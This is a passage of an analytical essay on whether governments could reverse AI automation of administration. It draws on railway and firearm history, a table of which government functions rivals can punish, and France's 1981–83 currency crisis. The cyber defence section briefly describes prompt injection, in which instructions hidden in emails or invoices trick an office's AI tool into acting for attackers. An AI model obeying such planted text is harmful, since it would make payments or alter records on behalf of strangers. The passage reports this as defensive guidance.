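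The statistics support the correlation more strongly than the explanation for it. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, and the reverse was not true, but Milner and Solstad acknowledge that this doesn't prove cause and effect. They have only 188 yearly observations at world level, and the biggest jumps in concentration followed major wars. Concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption, but their main model of individual countries and technologies explains only about 9% of the variation at that level, even with several other factors included.

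Some limits of the data matter more for a reversal. The data cover physical equipment but not management practices, and automated administration involves both. They stop covering each technology once its use starts to decline in its leading country, and they don't single out countries that gave up a technology while others kept it. Most importantly, they record what governments adopted but not what happened to those that adopted slowly, so it is possible that leaders hurried because they feared a punishment that would never have come.

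Milner and Solstad's case study of Swedish railways fits that possibility. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents argued that trains would spread cholera. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away. In the parliamentary session that began the next month, Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and the state soon agreed to pay for the main lines. By the early 1870s, these lines took almost 15% of government revenue.

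Everyone in the debate already knew that trains could move troops, so the war had made railways more urgent without changing the technology. The gradual spread of power among states seems to have mattered less. Concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. Sweden had gone a generation without railways and kept its independence. The delay presumably reduced its trade, since railways cut the price of moving freight by more than half.

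### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the usual example of a state that gave up a technology it already had, which makes it the closest historical parallel to reversing AI automation. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543. Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers, and massed gunners helped decide the civil wars that the Tokugawa family won. From 1603 the Tokugawa shogunate, the country's military government, brought gunmaking under its control, and the industry shrank over two centuries of peace. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin presented this as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon.

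Japan could let its weapons fall behind because outside pressure was low. It was an archipelago far from the European powers, and the shogunate closely watched its domestic rivals. When an American naval squadron arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, the pressure returned, and both the shogunate and the regional lords rushed to buy and build modern Western weapons. The case fits Dafoe's theory, in which states can make uncompetitive choices for a time.

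Historians accept the outline but not the idea that Japan gave up guns. The lords' armies kept units of gunners, and the shogunate licensed and registered firearms without abolishing them. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were common in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them against animals that damaged crops. Large-scale manufacture and improvement of weapons for war did fade, mostly because there were no wars. It is also hard to treat this decline as a public choice like a modern reversal, because ordinary people had no vote and the shogunate had an interest in keeping weapons from anyone who might challenge it.

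The aftermath is more useful for estimating a rivalry loss. In treaties signed in 1858, Japan gave up control of its own tariffs and let foreign consuls try their own citizens on Japanese soil. The shogunate fell ten years later. Japan stayed independent but did not recover full control of its tariffs until 1911. Old guns were only part of its weakness, because it also lacked steam warships and modern industry. Even so, the episode shows that a state can lose some of its sovereignty for half a century and still survive.

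Japan's case also shows how fast a state can recover a capability when others will sell it. Japan bought rifles and ships abroad and hired foreign instructors. A country that regretted going back to human officials could probably buy AI systems the same way, if the states and companies that made them were willing to sell.

### What AI would have to change

A bigger gap in strength would not by itself restore strong selection. The gap between Australia and Nauru is far larger than any that a reversal is likely to open between two rich countries, and Nauru is still independent. Stronger states would also have to become more willing or able to use their advantage.

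Weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Fazal warned that the norm against conquest would weaken if other countries failed to enforce it, and that states bordering great powers would then face the highest risk of extinction. Automating government would make little difference to the survival of a small state in that position unless the systems helped it defend itself.

AI could also make occupation easier. About half the states eliminated by force since 1816 later came back, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return. Conquerors have usually needed local people to collect taxes and keep order, and those people can refuse or sabotage the work. Automated administration and policing would need fewer of them. If that made conquered countries easier to hold, conquest would become more attractive, and some defeated states might never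 return. This is speculation, since no occupier has yet governed a country this way.

Sweden could wait a generation for railways, and Japan could rearm after the foreign ships had arrived. A state that had reversed automation would be in much more danger if its rivals' lead grew within months, because it might discover its weakness too late to catch up. The speed of AI progress therefore matters more than the size of its rivals' lead at the time of the reversal.

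Emulation requires much less than this. If several states competed closely in AI and their neighbours felt unsafe, fear could be enough to make a neighbour abandon its reversal of automation, even if no one was attacked. A minister who wanted to restore the AI systems could repeat Gripenstedt's argument about fortifications, and might win with it even if the offices had little to do with defence.

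## Which government functions rivals can actually punish

Gripenstedt's comparison with fortifications suited railways, which could carry troops, but not the poor relief that Swedish parishes provided in the same years, which had no defensive purpose. A modern state does both kinds of work, and reversing automation could return either kind to officials. The risk depends on each function's exposure, meaning how far poor performance lets rivals, firms or investors impose a loss on the state.

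### A test of exposure

Three questions give a rough idea of a function's exposure:

1. Does a rival gain when the function is slow or costly?
2. Can the people or firms it serves leave?
3. Does speed decide the outcome, or only how convenient the service is?

Interstate competition can punish a slow government office only if rival states gain from the delay or users can leave. Otherwise, the delay hurts residents but gives other states nothing to exploit, even when the work is urgent. For example, a late police car can be disastrous for the person who called it, but it doesn't help another state.

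Speed is harder to judge, because extra staff can shorten some delays. Suppose a case waits for time *w* in a queue, an official then needs time *h* to deal with it, and harm follows after time *a*. Hiring shortens *w* but barely changes *h*. A permit may take six months even though an official spends only two days on it, so hiring could remove most of the delay. When *h* alone is longer than *a*, no number of officials can prevent the harm, and the outcome depends on speed.

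Nobody has measured exposure across a whole government, so the ratings below are judgements. They assume a rich country at peace.

| Function | Does a rival gain? | Can users leave? | Does speed decide the outcome? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Yes, even in peacetime | Does not apply | Yes, in containing an attack | Very high |
| Battlefield decisions | Yes, in a war | Does not apply | Yes against missiles, less for planned strikes | High if war is likely |
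| Intelligence analysis | Yes | Does not apply | For warnings, not for long assessments | Fairly high |
| Customs | Foreign ports gain transit trade | Transit cargo can | For some goods | Medium |
| Business permits | Other countries gain investment | Yes, before they build | Seldom | Medium |
| Tax collection | Other countries gain shifted profits | Large companies can, on paper | No | Low to medium |
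| Policing | Little | Seldom | In emergencies | Low |
| Courts | Little, outside commercial cases | Companies often can, other people cannot | Seldom | Very low for most cases |
| Welfare decisions | No | Seldom | No, though delay hurts claimants | Very low |

### Cyber defence

Cyber defence is the clearest example of a government function that rivals can punish, because attackers do not wait for a war. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It blamed widely available hacking frameworks that attackers combine with cheap AI models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI had already warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these frameworks, Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

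American officials describe the same trend. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, traces such campaigns back to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order prescribes the term "super intelligence" for AI. It adds that the federal cyber security agency had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in August of a risk to physical services from AI-generated scripts aimed at the Siemens controllers that run pumps in the water and energy industries.

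According to the FBI, the software used in the attacks exploits many small mistakes in how an organisation's systems are set up, one after another, until it has administrative control, and does so much faster than a person could. If, to use invented numbers, an attacker needs ten minutes to get from a stolen password to a copy of a tax database, and an analyst needs twenty minutes to read the alert, check it and act, doubling the night shift would not help, because each analyst would still need twenty minutes. The FBI therefore advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials and cut off affected machines automatically, and to have staff review the incident afterwards.

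A state with human defenders is still in a better position than this example suggests. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A ministry that closes old accounts and updates its servers gives attackers far fewer weaknesses to exploit quickly. The current frameworks are also easy to detect because they generate a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

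Defenders can't simply automate as attackers do, either. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made this argument in September. An attack either works or fails, so an AI system can tell whether it has succeeded. Defence gives no such clear signal, and defenders act on systems that people are using, where a bad software update can shut down a company as thoroughly as an intruder can. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that automated defence is not yet ready to rely on.

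Chismon and the FBI disagree less than they seem to. The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking one account affects one person and staff can undo it in a minute, while disconnecting a hospital affects thousands of people and some of the harm is permanent. A government could let software lock accounts and keep a person in charge of disconnecting hospitals. It would lose little by returning most other cyber work to people.

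One part of the FBI's advice even counts in favour of a reversal. When an internal AI tool reads emails, invoices or customer messages from outside, attackers can hide instructions in them that trick the tool into acting for them. The FBI says such a tool must be unable to make payments, alter records or change system settings without human validation. Tax and benefits offices routinely read documents from strangers, so letting AI settle their cases exposes them to an attack that doesn't work on human officials, though officials also fall for forged papers.

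This balance could shift. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, and Futurescot describes a vision of "blue" agents that contain breaches at machine speed. If such agents become dependable, states without them will fall behind. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that don't. Even a country without enemies would be at risk. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without much changing their goals, and many of them want money.

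The autumn figures and warnings cover attacks, but they don't compare governments that automated their defences with governments that did not, so the size of the penalty for reversing automation is unknown. It is clearer how fast a penalty could appear. On 22 September Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the summer's record pace of software patches, and two months later the NCSC announced such a rise.

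### Decisions on the battlefield

Navies have used guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves since about 1980, because a missile a few seconds away leaves no time to discuss a response. No plausible reversal of automation would return that job to sailors. The dispute is about slower decisions that people still make, such as which vehicle or building to attack.

American policy favours speed. In October a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Two days earlier Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth top-level command running American operations (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).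 A Pentagon memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to leave their commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, according to First Amendment Watch, which takes the wording from the Congressional Research Service. In June 2026 President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, the Miami Herald reported. The order came in a memo meant to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

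Days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would define "human judgment" more clearly. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the military would keep records of how the system chose its targets. AI could take no part in decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But in the same draft, senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and assigned testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

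China and the European powers have also endorsed a human role in loose terms. At UN talks in 2018, China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Among other conditions, it had to be impossible for anyone to stop the weapon once it had started. France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. In 2022 Britain's defence ministry called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. None of these positions clearly requires a person to approve each shot. Governments afraid of falling behind would choose vague wording because a strict rule would bind them but not their rivals. Governments that couldn't agree on a definition would also choose vague wording.

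Critics of the speed argument doubt that faster targeting wins wars. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) centres on the distinction between efficiency, which saves time and labour, and efficacy, which achieves the aim of the war. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers and sensors in the jungles of Laos to find enemy supplies. The project was expensive and at best mildly successful, and people easily fooled the sensors. Precision weapons rose from 8% of what American forces fired in the 1991 Gulf War to 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Yet precision strikes on Iraq's senior leaders in 2003 failed to kill them and killed more than 100 civilians, and years of data-driven targeting in Afghanistan did not stop the insurgents from retaking the country.

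These examples are good evidence against pursuing speed for its own sake, but weaker evidence for reversing automation. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde don't show that a slower army would have done better in Iraq or Afghanistan. Their argument is also about choosing targets, which has little to do with stopping a missile.

Errors also happen with a person formally in charge. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Under the definition of automated administration, the system had effectively made the decision. Requiring a person to take part in the decision achieves little if that person has no time to doubt the machine, but allowing enough time may be a disadvantage in battle.

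How much a slower army would lose also depends on how easily rivals can get the same technology. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a single weapon. If armies can adapt commercial AI, it will spread fast and nobody will keep a lead for long. If the important uses come from secret military research, early adopters will keep their lead and a state that fails to adapt will lose more. Horowitz was writing about systems built for one narrow task, before AI agents could run a cyberattack.

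Fast diffusion could let a state that had reversed automation buy the systems back, as Japan bought rifles, but every neighbour could buy them too, including ones that were never a threat before. A state also has to know how to use the technology. Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918 and first imagined as a platform for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned it into a mobile airfield and changed naval war. An army that had spent ten years without AI systems would have to learn how to fight with them after it bought them, perhaps during a crisis.

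The threat of punishment by rivals matters most to states with a dangerous neighbour. Taiwan could hardly risk reversing the AI automation of its government. If New Zealand did so, it might become somewhat less useful to its allies, but it might never find out whether it had lost anything else.

### Intelligence analysis

Rivals benefit when a state misreads their plans. Governments already collect far more intercepted messages and satellite images than people can review, so a government that gave up machine sorting would leave most of them unexamined. Speed is decisive when an attack is hours away, but it matters much less for assessing what a foreign leader wants, which an analyst may work on for weeks.

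Data is most likely to mislead in that second kind of work. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde cite David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who worried that agencies would get better at counting examples of behaviour than at explaining them. They also recall the Human Terrain Teams that the United States sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to study local culture. Commanders arguably set the teams' findings aside as the wars came to depend on remote surveillance. An agency could return the explaining to people while keeping the sorting automatic, and it might even benefit.

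### Customers who can leave

Customs, permits and tax are exposed for a different reason. No enemy exploits a slow planning office, but a company can build elsewhere.

In a 2007 study, Agnès Bénassy-Quéré and colleagues found that efficient public institutions attracted foreign direct investment even after they accounted for each country's wealth. They defined efficiency broadly, to include the ease of starting a company, low corruption, secure property rights and reliable contract law. Human officials can supply most of these, so a country that replaced honest AI systems with honest clerks would keep those.

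Delay alone can still reduce foreign investment, and evidence on company tax gives a rough idea of how much. In 2003 Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen compared 25 studies and found that, on average, cutting a country's tax rate by one percentage point raised foreign direct investment there by 3.3%. If a company discounts future profits at 8% a year and a human permit office delays its whole project by six months, the project is worth about 3.8% less. For a company that pays 25% tax, this is like a rise in the rate to nearly 28%, which by the average estimate would cut foreign investment by about 9%.

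That would be a real loss, but this calculation probably overstates it. The studies vary widely, and a lot of foreign investment is in takeovers that need no building permit. Using a six-month delay also assumes that the government never hires enough people to clear the queue. The time an official spends on the file might delay the company by a week, which on the same assumptions would cut investment by less than half a percent.

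Exit is easiest when it requires only paperwork. Since 2014 Estonia has let foreigners start and run an Estonian company online, and more than 100,000 people have signed up for the digital identity this requires. Some businesses will clearly register where the administration is better. But most of these owners stayed at home, so other countries lost registrations and perhaps some tax, but not residents.

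The cost of delay is better established for customs. David Hummels and Georg Schaur estimated in 2013 that each day goods spend in transit costs as much as a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1%, or $300 to $1,050 on a $50,000 container. Importers serving the home market cannot avoid this cost, because goods for Auckland have to clear New Zealand customs. But a container bound for Switzerland can enter Europe through Rotterdam, Antwerp or Hamburg, and Singapore's port mainly handles cargo bound for other countries. Singapore would therefore risk much more than New Zealand if it had a person make every customs decision. Either country could keep fast electronic clearance for routine cargo and have people decide when to search, seize or fine.

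A tax office hardly needs speed, since a bill collected in June is worth almost as much as one collected in March. It is weakest at taxing large companies. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Differences in tax rates drive this, and human inspectors with good AI tools might limit it as well as an automated office would. If the inspectors had to give up those tools while the companies' advisers kept theirs, foreign treasuries would gain revenue.

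### Policing, courts and welfare

Rivals gain little from slow police work, and few people emigrate because of it. Online fraud is the exception, because gangs abroad can target the country where they are least likely to get caught. Policing it begins to resemble cyber defence.

Companies can leave a state's commercial courts by moving their legal home. Most of America's largest companies have theirs in Delaware, a state of about a million people, partly because expert judges there decide company disputes quickly and without a jury. After one of those judges struck down Elon Musk's pay package in 2024, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas. Tesla objected to the decision, not its speed, and Delaware's courts offer human judgement with published reasons. A state that took AI out of its commercial courts might therefore attract some companies and lose others. Criminal defendants and parents in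 custody disputes can't choose their courts this way, and rival countries gain nothing when those cases are delayed.

Welfare is the function least exposed to competition between states. People do respond to the size of benefits. When Denmark cut benefits for immigrants from outside the EU by about half in 2002, net immigration in that group fell by about 5,000 people a year, and it recovered when the government reversed the cut, according to a 2020 study by Ole Agersnap, Amalie Jensen and Henrik Kleven. But no comparable evidence shows people moving because an official instead of a computer approved the payment, or because it came two weeks late. If some claimants did leave, the treasury would save money, so their departure can't hurt a state the way losing a factory can.

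Australia has already reversed welfare automation on a small scale. Its Robodebt scheme used software to compare welfare payments with averaged yearly income, and sent people demands for debts that many of them did not owe. The government conceded in court in 2019 that this was unlawful, dropped the method, and in 2020 promised to refund A$721 million, a cost that came from the automation's errors. Australia kept its top credit rating, and no foreign government had reason to care. Robodebt was one scheme built on a crude formula, so it shows only that a state can escape foreign punishment when it drops a bad system in an office with little exposure to rivals. It doesn't show what happens when a state drops a good system that covers a whole ministry.

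### Do welfare savings pay for defence?

Defenders of automation can reasonably reply that even if no rival cares how a state runs its benefits offices, the money it saves there can pay for functions that rivals do care about. New Zealand's ministers made this link when they promised part of their savings to defence and the police.

Their savings of NZ$2.4 billion come to NZ$600 million a year, between 0.1% and 0.2% of the economy. Under its 2025 defence plan, New Zealand intended to spend NZ$12 billion over four years on new equipment and other military projects. If ministers gave all the savings to defence, they would cover a fifth of that spending, which is a serious amount. But much of the NZ$2.4 billion has nothing to do with who decides benefit claims.

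In *Government may need to rethink its search area* (Bolton and Ainsley, 2026), two consultants at Baringa argue that automating contact with citizens brings less improvement than departments expect, and that savings are likelier in the back office. Consultants have services to sell, so their view needs some discounting. If they are right, a government could bring people back to the decisions that claimants meet, at the counter and the appeals desk, and keep most of the savings.

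The reply also risks counting one cost twice, because the running-cost gap already includes the wages of the extra officials. Those wages weaken a state against its rivals only if it funds them by cutting a function exposed to competition instead of raising taxes slightly. Most rich countries have that choice. Ukraine, which has spent more than half its state budget on the war, has much less room to raise taxes, so paying more officials there does leave less money for ammunition.

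If AI also takes over much of the work in private companies, people will have fewer other jobs to go to, so the country will give up less output when it hires them as officials. Their wages would then move income from taxpayers to officials without making the country much poorer. This would weaken the argument from savings in the future where automation has gone furthest.

### Would a split last?

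A state could therefore keep using AI for cyber defence, missile defence and sorting intelligence, while restoring officials in welfare, most courts and much of the tax office. Governments already make similar distinctions, as New Zealand did in its staff cuts. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A single ministry could have both functions that rivals can punish and functions that they can't. People could decide the cases in a benefits office, but attackers would still probe its computers, so software would have to guard the network. The software might sometimes lock officials out by mistake, but an office with good paper procedures can survive that for a day.

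If a state kept automation in defence but returned civilian work such as pensions to people, foreign pressure would probably not end the arrangement, because the state would still be automated where rivals can hurt it. Domestic pressure is a greater threat, and it could come from opponents or supporters of automation. Voters who object to government by AI may object most to machines that choose whom to kill, and the arrangement would leave the state's drones in place. A later government might want to extend automation again, and it could do so cheaply because the state would still have the engineers, suppliers and contracts from its defence systems.

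Ministers could also stretch the meaning of security. They could argue that taxes pay for the army, customs officers look for weapons, and welfare records would help organise an evacuation. Each claim is partly true, and by combining them ministers could re-automate most of the work that a reversal had returned to officials, without admitting to a change of policy. A law that named the functions open to automation would at least force ministers to ask parliament before adding welfare administration.

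## France from 1981 to 1983, when a new government changed course under currency pressure

Investors can penalize a government for a policy without caring which of its offices is slow. One of the best-known examples began in France in May 1981, when voters chose a government that promised a much larger role for the state. Less than two years later, the government was cutting demand to protect its currency. People who doubt that a country can pursue policies different from those of other countries often cite this case.

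### The Socialist programme

François Mitterrand won the presidency on 10 May 1981, after the left had spent 23 years in opposition. Inflation was running at about 14% a year, and unemployment had reached a record 7.7%, according to TIME's *France*. The new government raised the minimum wage by 8% and the lowest welfare benefits by 25%, and hired 170,000 civil servants (Eloire and Dallery, 2023, *Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux*). It nationalised banks and industrial companies such as Thomson and Saint-Gobain. Over the following months it cut the working week from 40 hours to 39, added a fifth week of paid leave, lowered the retirement age to 60 and introduced a wealth tax.

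The franc came under attack ten days before Mitterrand took office. On 11 May, the day after the vote, it fell to the lowest rate that France's European agreements allowed and pulled other European currencies down with it, NZPA-Reuter's *French franc falls* reported. The outgoing ministers were only caretakers, so the Bank of France had to respond alone. It spent $5 billion, a third of its foreign reserves, and raised its discount rate to 18%, according to CVCE (2013), a research centre on European history.

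Some Socialists, including the ministers Michel Rocard and Jean-Pierre Chevènement, wanted an immediate, large devaluation, which they could have blamed on the previous government. Mitterrand refused, partly because he saw a stable franc as a sign of commitment to Europe, but the government devalued the franc for the first time on 4 October.

### Why defending a fixed exchange rate uses up reserves

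France belonged to the European Monetary System (EMS), which had begun in 1979. Its members agreed on a central exchange rate for each pair of currencies, and most of them promised to keep the market rate within 2.25% of it. When people sold francs for German marks and the franc reached its floor, the Bank of France had to buy francs with marks or dollars. It could create francs but not marks or dollars, so its reserves shrank as the selling continued. Other central banks would lend it more, but France had to repay those loans.

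Raising interest rates gives people a reason to keep their francs, but the reason is weak once they expect a devaluation. Suppose they think there is a probability *p* that the franc will lose a share *d* of its value within a month. Selling pays if

*p* × *d* > *i*

where *i* is the extra interest that francs earn over marks in that month. With an even chance of an 8% devaluation, the expected loss from holding francs is 4%. If French interest rates are ten points a year above German ones, holding francs earns less than 1% extra in the month. The gap would have to be about 48 points a year to make up for the risk. Sellers also risk little, since if the devaluation doesn't come they can buy their francs back at almost the same price.

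A government can also forbid people to sell its currency. France tightened its existing exchange controls in May 1981. A resident who wanted foreign shares then had to buy the foreign currency from another resident who was selling some, so the purchase no longer reduced the reserves. Trade was harder to control. An importer who feared a devaluation could pay a German supplier early, and an exporter could be slow to bring earnings home. Both could do this legally, and both left the Bank of France with fewer marks.

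By the end of 1982, all of France's remaining reserves were borrowed, as Élisabeth Guigou, one of Mitterrand's advisers, reported in a confidential note dated 7 January 1983. A second note put net foreign borrowing in 1982 at between $9 billion and $12 billion. As the franc fell, the debt took more francs to repay. A $10 billion loan was worth about 54 billion francs at the 1981 exchange rate and 76 billion at the 1983 rate.

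Good economic policy doesn't always protect a fixed exchange rate. In the summer of 1993, investors attacked the franc again, even though French inflation was lower than Germany's. French reserves probably fell by $32 billion in one week, according to the Los Angeles Times article *$55 Billion Spent to Support Franc in July* (1993). The members of the European Monetary System then widened the permitted band from 2.25% to 15%, which removed most of the commitment to a fixed rate.

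### From stimulus to austerity

France's growth made its currency problem worse. Its economy grew by 2.5% in 1982, while West Germany's shrank by 0.4% and the US economy by 1.8%. French households bought more foreign goods, and foreign customers bought fewer French ones. France also paid for its oil in dollars, and the dollar rose from 5.44 francs in 1981 to 7.61 in 1983. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy (2011), in *1983 : le « tournant » en question*, put the 1982 trade deficit at a record 102 billion francs. The deficit with West Germany grew from 23 billion to 39 billion in a year.

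Devaluation should reduce a trade deficit by making imports more expensive at home and exports cheaper abroad. At first it increases the deficit, because importers pay the higher prices immediately, while customers take a year or more to change what they buy. Investors who saw the deficit grow after October 1981 had reason to expect another devaluation, and therefore to sell francs. Jérôme Vignon, an adviser at the finance ministry, warned of this spiral in November 1981.

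France devalued the franc three times in 18 months. Germany raised the value of the mark each time, so the franc fell further against the mark than it would have from the French devaluations alone.

| Date | Change in the franc | Change in the mark | Rise in the price of a mark in francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1981 | −3% | +5.5% | about 9% |
| 12 June 1982 | −5.75% | +4.25% | about 11% |
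| 21 March 1983 | −2.5% | +5.5% | about 8% |

Together these changes made a mark about 30% dearer in francs.

The government began to tighten economic policy long before the third devaluation. In October 1981 Jacques Delors, the finance minister, froze 15 billion francs of spending, and a month later he publicly called for a pause in the reforms. The second devaluation was accompanied by a freeze on prices and on all wages except the minimum wage. The government also promised to keep the 1983 budget deficit within 3% of GDP, according to Védrine's *Les mondes de François Mitterrand*. Delegates jeered when Pierre Mauroy, the prime minister, announced the wage freeze to the congress of the CGT, the largest union federation, according to a press report of the time, Papers Past's *Austerity for France*. Prices still rose by an average of 11.8% in 1982 and 9.6% in 1983, much faster than in West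 Germany.

By early 1983 Mitterrand's circle had split, and one group wanted to take the franc out of the EMS and let it fall. Mauroy called them the "evening visitors" because they saw the president privately at the Élysée. They included the industrialist Jean Riboud and several ministers, among them Laurent Fabius. Leaving was a serious option, since France had twice left an earlier European currency arrangement, in 1974 and 1976. In February Mitterrand asked his adviser François-Xavier Stasse to find the statement that had justified the 1974 exit. But leaving would not have spared France from austerity because, as Galeazzi and Duchaussoy point out, a franc without support would have faced even more speculation, making tight policy more necessary.

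The other group, which included Mauroy, Delors and most of the president's economic advisers, wanted to stay in the European Monetary System. Mauroy explained in an interview, now in the Archives de Lille, that the franc might have fallen steeply outside the system, above all against the dollar. Imports priced in dollars would then have cost more, and inflation would have risen.

On 21 March 1983 Mitterrand decided to keep France in the European Monetary System. At a meeting in Brussels, Germany accepted most of the currency adjustment, and in exchange France promised to tighten economic policy further. Four days later Delors announced ten measures to cut domestic demand by 65 billion francs, almost two-thirds of the previous year's trade deficit. Taxpayers paid a surcharge of 1% of their income, and French travellers could take only $285 abroad (Painton, Bonfante and Sancton, *The Battle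 for the Franc*, TIME, 1983). Wages stopped rising automatically with prices, according to Citéco, the economics museum in Paris.

### Did the government have a choice?

In the usual account, the Socialists tried to stimulate the French economy on their own, the outside world made that impossible, and they gave in. Fulla (2023), in *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was* (Contemporary European History), traces how this account spread. Politicians of the right liked it because it made the Socialists look incompetent, and much of the left told it as a story of betrayal. Delors, a possible presidential candidate in the 1990s, presented himself as the first to see the need for austerity. Fulla argues that Delors's memoirs and a popular book by two journalists then shaped what other participants remembered.

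The danger was still real. Warlouzet, in *The spectre of the 1983 French financial crisis*, concluded from British, German and Bundesbank archives that fear of a financial crisis and an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rescue did produce a turning point in March 1983. Negotiations between France and Germany largely resolved the crisis. The fear of a crisis also fits the confidential notes about borrowed reserves, which were not written for voters.

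Eloire and Dallery accept that the pressure existed but doubt that it left only one option. In about 170 documents from the files of presidential advisers, they found that supporters of austerity had concentrated on the most alarming figures. The trade deficit had worsened much less in volume than in money terms, partly because the devaluations had raised import prices. The world economy was also about to recover. American growth reached 4.6% in 1983 and 7.2% in 1984, which helped French exports, and the French trade deficit fell to 62.5 billion francs in 1983. Robert Eisner, an American economist whom Rocard had asked for a report, concluded that summer that France should have let the franc float.

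This is good evidence that waiting might have worked, but it is weaker than it looks because the trade deficit fell in 1983 partly as a result of the government already squeezing French demand, which cut imports. The advisers also couldn't know that the recovery would arrive. Mauroy later explained that the government had counted on a recovery that forecasters promised for 1982, and it had not come. Because the reserves were borrowed, a second wrong forecast could have been very expensive.

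Eloire and Dallery also found few signs that the advisers had converted to free-market economics. Guigou drew up a sheet with one column headed "Thatcher" and another "Us", to show how the French plan differed from British policy. Personal influence seems to have mattered more than ideas. Guigou, Stasse and Christian Sautter, all at the Élysée, worked with colleagues in the offices of Mauroy and Delors. Most of this group were under 40 and had passed through the same elite schools and state careers, which made it easier for them to agree and coordinate. Their opponents were a looser mixture of ministers, businessmen and friends of the president. A related study, *France's 1983 "turn toward austerity" as a regulatory process* (Eloire, 2020), lists only 34 people who took part in the argument.

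Fulla objects mainly to the word "neoliberal". He argues that the 1981 stimulus was small, at about 1% of GDP, compared with 2% for a right-wing government's stimulus in 1975. Austerity then came in gradually from late 1981, rather than through a sudden conversion in 1983. The large free-market reforms, such as financial deregulation and privatisation, came later in the decade. The French officials who designed the austerity plan admired West Germany and saw Margaret Thatcher's Britain as an example to avoid. Some of the change was therefore emulation, which had begun before the crisis peaked. Asselain (2018), in *L'incartade socialiste de 1981*, gives more weight to March 1983 as a political break in which the government reversed its priorities, but also finds strong continuity with the policies of the late 1970s.

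Much of this disagreement is about what to call the change. The evidence is fairly clear that, under this pressure, France could not keep its exchange rate, its faster growth and its higher inflation all at once for much longer. It could have given up the exchange rate, at some risk, but Mitterrand kept it largely for the sake of Europe and the relationship with Germany. According to his adviser Jacques Attali, he said in February 1983 that he was torn between building Europe, which required the EMS, and social justice, which the EMS limited.

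### Competition as a justification

In a 2002 article, the political scientists Colin Hay and Ben Rosamond argued that leaders can justify reforms voters would otherwise resist by presenting global competition as an outside force that leaves them no choice. This can work however strong the competition really is. Some leaders believe what they say, and their belief shapes policy. A government that expects capital to flee may give way before any has moved, so nobody finds out whether it would have left.

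Stasse, for example, warned in the winter of 1982–83 that continuing the stimulus would force France to turn to the IMF within 18 months. In early March he told Mitterrand that leaving the EMS would reduce France's freedom, and in May he wrote that the government was letting the country believe in an alternative that did not exist. Yet in late July, according to notes that the political scientist Matus Halas found and Fulla describes, Stasse advised the president to use the summer break to leave the EMS quietly. He reasoned that the March measures had steadied the franc, making an exit safer. Asked about the notes decades later, Stasse said he did not remember them.

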